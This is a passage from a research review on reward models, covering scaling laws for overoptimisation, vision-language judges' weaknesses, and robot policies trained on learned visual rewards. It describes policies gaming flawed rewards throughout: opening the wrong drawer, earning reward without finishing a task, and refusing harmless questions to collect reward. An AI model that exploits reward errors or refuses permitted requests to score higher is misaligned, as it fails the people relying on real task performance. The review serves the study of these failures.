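Instructions such as "clear the table but do not move the glass" require a model to handle negation. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an affirmation bias, a tendency to choose the caption "X is present" when the correct one says there is no X. A reward model with this bias might give a high score for doing what the user ruled out.

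The evidence on whether larger models handle negation better is mixed. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models scored near chance on negated captions, and argues that the cause is partly how models compare images with text, not only a lack of examples. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites NegVQA, a benchmark of negated questions on which smaller models lost more accuracy. Size therefore seems to reduce the problem in models that answer questions. A CLIP-style model may gain less from size because it has to compress the whole caption into one vector, where a "not" can easily get lost. Moraitaki and colleagues found that SpaceVLM, a correction designed for negation, helped substantially in several languages, including English. Jeung and colleagues found that larger models also don't reliably give fewer contradictory scores when an instruction is reworded.

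Increasing model size has helped least with judging the order of events. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) showed models short clips of events such as falling objects and explosions, and asked whether each was playing forwards or backwards. Half the clips were reversed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.3% |
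| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning effort | 61.1% |
| People | 89.2% |

Ten times as many parameters made no difference to Qwen's accuracy. More reasoning didn't help, and Gemini's accuracy fell slightly as its reasoning effort rose. Giving GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of four raised its accuracy by half a point. Most models tended to answer "forwards", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of the clips.

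Fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on up to 5,000 examples left them near 50%. Matta and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack basic assumptions about cause and effect. But they didn't fine-tune the image encoder, so the experiment can't rule out that the encoder had already discarded the information about motion.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, which is that video models get the order of events largely from the position numbers attached to the frames and less from what changes between frames. When the researchers made the two conflict, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy on reversed videos than a smaller model did, although its remaining answers followed the images more decisively.

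*Chronological Blindness* (Goswami and Deep, 2026) also reports that parameter count doesn't predict how well models order the stages of a process. The evidence is weak because the study used simple computer-drawn pictures and compared mostly unrelated models, some of which scored zero for answering in the wrong format.

Trouble telling forwards from backwards does little harm to many rewards. Videos of a drawer opening and closing may show the same frames in opposite order, but the last frame is enough to tell them apart. The weakness matters more when the final state looks the same either way, as when a robot should press a button before lifting a lid. The newest models have probably improved. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests of finding when something happens in a video, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6, compared with 35.9 for a specialist system and 28.6 for the next-best frontier model. Those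 tests don't measure whether a model can tell forwards from backwards, so it would be useful to run Matta and colleagues' clips through the current models.

### What the image or the instruction leaves out

Better perception can't help when the evidence isn't in the image. Budzianowski and colleagues found that in a public dataset of a robot moving chess pieces, lighting often completely obscures the view from the camera at the arm. If that is the only view, a successful move and a failed one can look the same, and any model has to give both the same score.

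This puts a limit on accuracy that doesn't depend on the model. For each possible video $o$, let $q(o)$ be the share of episodes with that video in which the robot really succeeded. The lowest error rate that any yes-or-no reward can reach is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(q(o),\,1-q(o)\big)\big].$$

Suppose glare hides the outcome in 30% of episodes, half of those episodes succeed, and the outcome is clearly visible in the rest. The lowest possible error rate is then 15%. A larger model may get closer to 15%, but getting below it requires a better view of the outcome.

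Information can also be missing from the instruction. Another dataset that Budzianowski and colleagues examined shows a toy excavator with the instruction "Dig grass and dump in dump truck". The instruction doesn't specify how much grass to dig, so it is unclear when the task is half done or finished. The model's progress estimates often fell during the episodes, when they should have risen.

A more capable model can fill some gaps of this kind because it may know what people usually mean, but it can't know that this user wants three scoops. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the reward will be wrong if the description leaves out too much of what the person intends. They suggest using a model that can discuss the task with the user first.

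Giving a few people the same frames and instruction can show whether an error comes from the model or from its inputs. If they agree on a score and the model gives a different one, a better model may fix the error. If they can't agree, or they agree on a score that the simulator or a second camera shows is wrong, another camera or a clearer instruction would help more than a better model.

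## Whether larger reward models resist overoptimisation

Larger reward models seem harder to exploit in the settings researchers have tested. Policies trained on them usually reach higher true quality in both text and image generation. In the main experiment on text, however, true quality still fell when optimisation went far enough, and a larger reward model only delayed the fall. A search found no comparable experiment with robots.

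### Accuracy and exploitability

Exploitability is how much a policy can gain from a reward model's errors when training searches for high scores, and the set used to measure accuracy may not contain those errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the error on an output $y$ for an input $x$ as

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y),$$

where $r^{\star}$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ is the score that training uses. Accuracy depends on the typical size of this gap over a test set. Exploitability depends on the gap at whichever outputs score highest.

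A larger reward model may have fewer errors for a policy to find. Or its errors may only be rarer, so it takes more optimisation to reach them and a test set is less likely to reveal them.

These hypotheses are hard to tell apart when optimisation is light. Best-of-n sampling, for example, generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In an invented example, one output in 100 is bad but scores higher than every good output under a small reward model, compared with one in 10,000 under a large one. The table shows the chance that best-of-n picks a bad output.

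| Outputs sampled | Small reward model | Large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The large model looks safe at 100 samples, but at 10,000 it does as badly as the small one did at 100. A test set of 500 outputs would probably not reveal this either, since it has a 95% chance of containing none of the large model's errors. Separating the hypotheses requires continuing to optimise and measuring the true reward along the way.

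### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether larger reward models resist overoptimisation in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model.

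They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is zero at the start and grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that used to be unlikely. For best-of-n it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, and the true reward set to zero at the start, two simple curves fitted the results:

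$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly exploitation lowers it. Each method has its own values of both. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both change smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fits every size, while $\beta$ falls roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger reward model therefore reduces the effect of exploitation in reinforcement learning, but doesn't make the true reward rise faster at first.

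To find the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^{*})=\beta d^{*}.$$

The height follows because $\beta\log d^{*}=\alpha-\beta$, which leaves only $\beta$ inside the bracket. The table uses illustrative values, with $\alpha=1$.

| $\beta$ | Peak distance $d^{*}$ | KL divergence at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is lost |
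|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 | 54.6 |

In reinforcement learning, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the peak 3.7 times as high and more than seven times as far away. In best-of-n, the peak is at $\alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ only doubles both. The peak is also hard to predict in reinforcement learning because its distance depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.30 instead of 0.25, the peak comes at about half the distance. Stopping too late can greatly reduce the true reward. With $\beta=0.5$, a policy at distance 20.1, where the peak would be for $\beta=0.25$, has a true reward of about −10.

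Under these laws, there is a peak as long as $\beta$ is above zero, so larger reward models only postpone overoptimisation. If $\beta$ kept falling with the logarithm of size, it would reach zero at some finite size, but the experiment does not support extrapolating that far.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite.

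### Why true reward falls at all

Random noise in the scores isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. When optimisation pushes the score up, the true reward rises by the fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of the increase. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half the apparent gain is real. If its variance is a quarter as large, 80% is real. In neither case does the true reward go down.

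The true reward goes down only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. They expect errors of this kind to account for most of $\beta$. A test set drawn from ordinary outputs can measure the reward model's noise well and still miss these errors.

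A reward model's accuracy may be a decent guide to how easily it can be exploited. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would resist overoptimisation equally well, whether they reached that error through more parameters or more data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, size helps only by making the model more accurate, and better data would help just as much.

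Larger reward models may not match human judgement as well as this size trend suggests, because the "true" reward came from a GPT-3 model and all the reward models under test were GPT-3 models too. A 3-billion-parameter network can probably copy a 6-billion-parameter network of the same design, including its quirks, much more closely than a 3-million-parameter network can. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that the laws may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

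### A ceiling set by the data

More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced exploitation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

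where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm comes from a selection problem. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and in their model nothing is known about the rest, so the best strategy is to pick the best output among those compared. The largest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations, about 24%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may start to exploit the reward model.

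The experiments support slow growth of this kind. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward, and the reward models tested had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ for all three sizes. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from the starting policy, without training a new policy.

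The ceiling doesn't depend on the size of the reward model, but the proof assumes that the model has no information beyond its comparisons. CLIP, used zero-shot, has $M=0$, so its ceiling would be zero, yet a humanoid learned to kneel with CLIP as its reward model. The information CLIP used came from pretraining, which the theorem leaves out. A large benefit from scale is still possible, but it would have to come from what a larger model learns in pretraining.

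### Judges that answer in text

Generative language models are closer in design to the models that now score robot videos. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of stories, and trained policies on those judgments. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the ground truth. The paper reports quality as an Elo rating, as in chess, where a higher number means more wins.

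With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only a verdict, the best rating rose from 1,488 with the 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with the 8-billion one and 1,719 with the 14-billion one. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. Size helped less steadily when judges reasoned before answering, with the best rating falling from 1,507 at 8 billion parameters to 1,451 at 14 billion.

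The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate test, a judge trained a better policy when it was partly trained and 79.2% accurate than after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. These results are fairly direct evidence that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit, and they count against Gao and colleagues' idea that equally accurate reward models are equally robust.

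Some of the gap may come from the ground truth, which also answers without reasoning and may share weaknesses with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one set-up, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line. A ground truth that rates such stories highly may itself be exploitable.

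Comparing models from different families shows how much the training recipe can matter. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight text reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a weakness. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most kinds of exploit than several smaller models, including a 3-billion-parameter one from another developer.

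### RewardDance: images and video

The main visual evidence comes from ByteDance, which makes the image generator Seedream and the video generator Seedance. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned InternVL models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images made from the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a new image is better than a reference image. The references are the highest-ranked of up to 16 images that the generator made before it was trained on this reward.

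People then judged the results. For images, they checked whether each picture showed the key elements of its prompt, on a scale up to 100. For videos, they compared the trained generator's output with the original's, and the table gives the share judged better minus the share judged worse.

| | No reward training | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, familiar data (%) | | 64.7 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
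| Reward accuracy, public data (%) | | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev images | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0 images | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Video from text | | +28% | +32% | +41% | +45% | +49% |
| Video from an image | | +29% | +34% | +37% | +41% | +47% |

Quality rises with reward model size in every row of human judgements, apart from a tiny dip for FLUX, an open image generator. The gains continue up to 26 billion parameters, whereas Lian and colleagues' video reward models gained little accuracy beyond 8 billion.

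The image test has only 240 prompts. If each counted as a single pass or fail, the standard error would be almost 3 points for each score and about 4 for the difference between two scores, though using the same prompts for every model should reduce the error in the difference. By that estimate, the 9.9-point gap between the smallest and largest reward models for Seedream is probably real, but the 2.9-point gap for FLUX may be due to chance. The two video trends come from separate tasks, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

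Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model on written explanations from a stronger model also raised Seedream's score, from 81.6 to 83.6. This gain was more than half as large as the gain from moving to 26 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on public data predicts the final result better than accuracy on familiar data. This is hard to establish with only five reward models. For Seedream, the gain correlates at 0.89 with accuracy on public data and 0.82 with accuracy on familiar data. For FLUX, the correlation is lower for public data (0.75) than for familiar data (0.88).

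### Does high variance mean no hacking?

Wu and colleagues claim that their large reward models resist hacking. Late in training, scores from the 1- and 2-billion-parameter models converge to a narrow range, while scores from the 26-billion-parameter model stay spread out. The researchers take this spread as proof that the generator still produces varied images and hasn't settled on one way to exploit the reward model.

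A narrow range of scores can be a warning sign, because a generator that uses the same trick on every prompt will get similar scores throughout, but so will one that does every prompt well. A generator whose images are all excellent and score 0.9 has zero variance in its scores. Another that gets 0.9 through a trick on half its images and 0.3 for poor images on the rest has a variance of 0.09, so it would look healthier by Wu and colleagues' criterion.

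The spread also depends on the reward model. One model may give the same set of images probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99, while another gives them probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. Having all five reward models score one fixed set of images would test this directly. If the 26-billion-parameter model already has the widest spread on that set, its spread during training is weak evidence that the images varied. One could also measure how much the images differ.

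Razin and colleagues found that high variance also tends to speed up learning. The largest reward model could therefore produce the best generator by making it learn faster, even if the reward model is no harder to exploit than smaller ones.

The human ratings are better evidence, and they are consistent with the claim that larger reward models produce better generators. They can't establish that larger reward models resist hacking, because Wu and colleagues report them only for the finished generators. With the 1-billion-parameter reward model, Seedream ended 0.8 points above its starting level. It may never have improved much, or it may have improved by several points and then lost most of them to overoptimisation. Rating images from a few earlier checkpoints would show which happened.

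The ratings also mainly cover whether an image matches its prompt, which is what the reward model learned to judge. If the generator gained reward by making all its images look alike or less natural, that might not show up in these ratings. On GenEval, a public test of image generators, training raised Seedream's score from 0.69 to 0.79 and FLUX's from 0.66 to 0.75. This confirms that the method works, but there is no breakdown by reward-model size.

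### When the policy is the larger model

Claims about scale and reward hacking often concern the size of the policy. Luo and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), for the finding that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more effectively. Pan and colleagues varied the capacity of the agents' models, their training time, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, agents past a certain level of capability adopted a new behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply.

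By contrast, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that scaling reduces hacking but does not eliminate it. They too scaled the policy, using Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and their rewards came mostly from fixed rules. Neither study therefore tests whether a larger reward model is harder to exploit.

In Yao and colleagues' main task, the policy receives an image and a question, which it should answer if harmless and refuse if risky. One reward checks only whether the policy answered or refused. Another also counts the words the reply shares with a reference answer. After training, a 235-billion-parameter model classified which replies were reward hacking, such as refusing to answer a harmless question.

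| Policy size | Hacking, answer-or-refuse reward | Hacking, reward with reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With the answer-or-refuse reward, even the 32-billion-parameter policy gave a worse reply after reinforcement learning than before it in 54.9% of cases. A better reward helped about as much as a much larger policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy with the reference answer showed less reward hacking than the 32-billion-parameter policy without it.

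The reward formula suggests why larger policies did better. On a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If the policy thinks a question is risky with probability $q$, refusing pays better when

$$3q-1.5(1-q)\;>\;-3q+1.5(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac13 .$$

In the training set, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were risky. Refusing everything earns more than answering everything when over 33% of questions are risky, so a policy that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would earn slightly more by refusing them all. A penalty of 0.01 per word lowers this threshold to about 23% if answers are 100 words long and refusals are 10 words long. A policy that can tell the questions apart earns most by answering the harmless ones, provided its answers aren't very long. The flaw in this reward therefore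 mainly affects policies that have trouble telling the questions apart, and larger policies presumably have this trouble less often.

If this explanation is right, size should help much less when a trick earns more reward than the intended behaviour even for a policy that understands the image perfectly. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test of this kind, in which one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other replies lost 1 point. They trained policies of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with three learning algorithms. Across these sizes, the hacking rate stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO, but it fell with size from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO. These results mostly fit the explanation, though DAPO is an exception.

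Different rewards, then, probably explain why these results disagree with those of Pan and colleagues. A more capable policy gets closer to the behaviour that earns the most reward, so capability reduces hacking when that behaviour is doing the task and increases it when that behaviour is an exploit. The starting policy may matter too. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already answer questions about images, and penalised them for moving far from the starting policy, so the larger models may have given fewer bad replies before reinforcement learning began. But training did create new failures. In several settings, including some at 32 billion parameters, hacking was more common among replies whose reward had gone up than among replies in general.

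Results with learned reward models are mixed too. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. Raychev and colleagues, who used reasoning judges, found that larger policies peaked earlier. The true rating peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion one, and at about step 460, near the end of training, for the smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak, so stopping its training earlier would have helped more than using a smaller policy. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the full Seedream gained 3.2 points when the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, while a version with about a fifth as many parameters as the full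 Seedream gained 1.8.

### What is missing for robots

A search found no robot experiment that trains policies on reward models of several sizes and tracks true success as the reward rises. Rocamonde and colleagues varied the size of CLIP for their simulated humanoid but reported success rates only for the selected policies. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares policies trained with rewards based on different vision-language models, but such models usually differ in more than size. Luo and colleagues trained robot policies on Robometer and RoboReward 8B and checked them against the simulator, but did not compare model sizes.

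Their set-up would suit the missing experiment well. One could train two copies of the same starting policy, one with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward and one with the 8-billion-parameter version, and plot the reward and the simulator's success rate at every checkpoint. If the larger model is harder to exploit, success should peak later and higher with it. The experiment would need several training runs per model size.

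Until someone does this, it's hard to know how far the results from images carry over to robots. Wu and colleagues' training method follows the gradient of the score through the reward model and into the image, so the generator can make whatever small change to the pixels raises the score most. A robot policy usually gets only the score, and it can only produce images of things that a robot can physically do. It should therefore be unable to exploit many of a small reward model's errors, which may reduce the advantage of a larger one. But it can still exploit an error if the outcome the model misjudges is one the robot can easily produce.

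## What robot policies exploit in learned visual rewards

Robot policies exploit learned visual rewards, mainly through failures that look like progress. In one 2026 experiment, robots earned reward without getting a nut onto its peg. In another, they earned reward for opening the wrong drawer. The success rate in the drawer experiment rose at the same time, so the exploit did not show up in the usual way, as reward rising without success.

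### Early reports of robustness

Baumli and colleagues logged both the CLIP reward and the simulator's true reward while their agents trained. CLIP's mistakes caused a steady gap between the two, but both kept rising. They reported no reward hacking within their training budget. They defined hacking as the true reward falling while the CLIP reward keeps rising.

This shows that the true reward does not fall within that amount of training in those environments, and it may never fall. It is only weak evidence about exploitation that occurs while the true reward is rising. Suppose training raises the share of episodes in which an agent lifts the right object from 20% to 40%, and the share in which it lifts a wrong one from 10% to 30%. The true reward has doubled, so this definition does not count the change as hacking, even though the agent now lifts a wrong object three times as often.

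Baumli and colleagues' reward may offer some protection against this error, because it scores the goal's caption relative to the captions of other goals. If one of those other captions is "lift the wrong object", doing that should lower the reward. But they report only total returns, which don't show how often their agents achieved the wrong goal.

Rocamonde and colleagues call their rewards "remarkably robust" if the model is large enough, but leave the question of whether the rewards withstand optimisation pressure to future work. Their kneeling result is still some evidence that the largest model's reward does, because the highest-scoring behaviour that training found was the right one. Policies trained with the three smaller models may have hacked the reward, if they settled on a pose that outscored kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues also advise monitoring agents independently of the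 reward that trained them.

### Rewards for an unfinished task

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the released 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL looked at frames from the episode so far and answered 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. The reward from these answers rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs.

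To measure the model's errors, the researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips, each starting at the beginning and running one step longer than the last. The model gave a reward to 5.3% of the clips in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg, but to only 0.6% of those in which it was. It often gave a reward of 1 when the robot had only picked up the nut.

Gumbsch and colleagues blame the high frequency of false positives. But 5.3% isn't especially high, and the ratio between the two rates seems more important. A policy can learn to return to the few unfinished states that earn a reward. If it is rewarded at every step, it can stay there and keep accumulating reward, whereas finishing the task would usually stop the rewards.

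Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the instruction. A second copy of Qwen3-VL, with 8 or 32 billion parameters, receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five clips that the reward model misjudged. It then writes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on the clips. The researchers repeat this 100 times per run and keep the best instruction from ten runs. The score for an instruction $p$ is

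$$\hat O(p)=\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that correctly get no reward and TPR is the share of finished clips that correctly get one. Removing one percentage point of false positives therefore counts as much as raising TPR from 0 to 100%.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before and after | Finished clips rewarded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
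| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

On the last task, the new instruction removes a small number of false rewards, but also four-fifths of the correct ones. Policies trained with it still did better than those trained with the original instruction, which supports the view that false rewards do more harm than missed ones.

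The zeros are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose each instruction on the same clips they used to measure it. Some of the instructions also describe the demonstrations better than the task. Two for closing a box with its cover require the box to be off the table, and another describes a blue stick as red. The trained policies are better evidence. With one reward at the end of each episode, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, it raised success by about 20% after 100 episodes and matched a hand-written success test, over three runs.

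Gumbsch and colleagues also compared two sizes of reward model from one family, which robot studies rarely do. They trained policies to close the box and to push a mug under a coffee machine, using the original instructions and rewards from either the 8- or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Over five runs per task, the larger model did not substantially improve the policies and sometimes made them worse. Rewriting the instruction for the smaller model helped much more.

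This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that a larger model gives a robot a better reward, though it covers only two tasks and two model sizes. The comparison reports success rates but not the predicted reward, so the 32-billion model may have given too many false rewards or too few correct ones. Gumbsch and colleagues say the result agrees with RoboRewardBench, but the larger Qwen3-VL in that benchmark was a different model, the 30-billion mixture-of-experts. The 32-billion model was more accurate than the 8-billion one on other benchmarks, so either that advantage disappears in these simulated scenes or it doesn't help the policy.

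Demo2Reward uses only clips of robots progressing toward the correct goal. None shows a robot performing the right action on the wrong object, so an instruction can score perfectly on the clips and still fail to detect that mistake.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues test for this failure. A simulated robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. The upper drawer starts partly open. An episode is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it doesn't, and the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the episode is a wrong-object failure. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which is not an input to the reward models.

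Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into short sequences of movements. It had learned from demonstrations, and it succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained copies of it for 5,040 episodes each, with different rewards, and tested them on 512 episodes. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

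| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer (4B) | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8B) | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%, which the success rate alone doesn't show. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 percentage points in the five Robometer runs, and by at most 4.1 points in the five runs that used the simulator's reward. Three more runs of each kind showed the same pattern.

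Even the gain in success is less impressive than it looks. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from episodes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With the simulator's reward, success rose by 14.5 points, and only 3.7 of those came from such episodes.

Robometer recommends a somewhat different reward, which applies a penalty at each step until the predicted chance of success exceeds 0.6. With this reward, success rose by 5.7 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the prediction passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and on average it did so sooner in the wrong-object failures. Pulling the wrong drawer was therefore a quick way to end the penalty.

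The policies behaved similarly on a real Franka Research 3 arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each kind of policy, without further training on the robot.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

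The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clear, but it could be much smaller or larger than measured. The rise in success under Robometer could still be due to chance.

### Why the accuracy figure looks good

On the starting policy's 512 episodes, Robometer did fairly well by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.850 for telling successes from failures. But its AUROC for telling successes from wrong-object failures alone was only 0.539, barely better than chance.

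The overall figure hides this because most failures are of an easier kind. The starting policy failed 424 times. In 72 of those episodes it opened the wrong drawer, and in the other 352 it mostly made little progress. The overall AUROC is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850 .$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

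Luo and colleagues traced the error by changing the instruction and scoring the same videos again. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome, so Robometer does use the instruction to identify the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", however, episodes where the robot opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those where it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher, but by a smaller margin (4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale). Neither model seems to connect the word "middle" or "top" with a particular drawer. A clearer instruction of the kind Demo2Reward finds may therefore not be enough.

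### Which outcomes training multiplies

Training can make wrong-object failures more common even when successes score higher. Recall that, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy reweights each episode in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. Grouping episodes by outcome $c$ gives

$$p_\beta(c)=\frac{p_0(c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\sum_{c'}p_0(c')\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c'\big]},$$

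where $p_0(c)$ is how often the starting policy produces that outcome.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all episodes, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. To simplify, we assume that every episode with the same outcome gets the same score, and set $1/\beta=2$.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | Share × multiplier | New share |
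|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase as other failures decrease. The real policies ended at 27% and 25%. In a related experiment with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues observed this shift directly by comparing the same test episodes before and after training. Across five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

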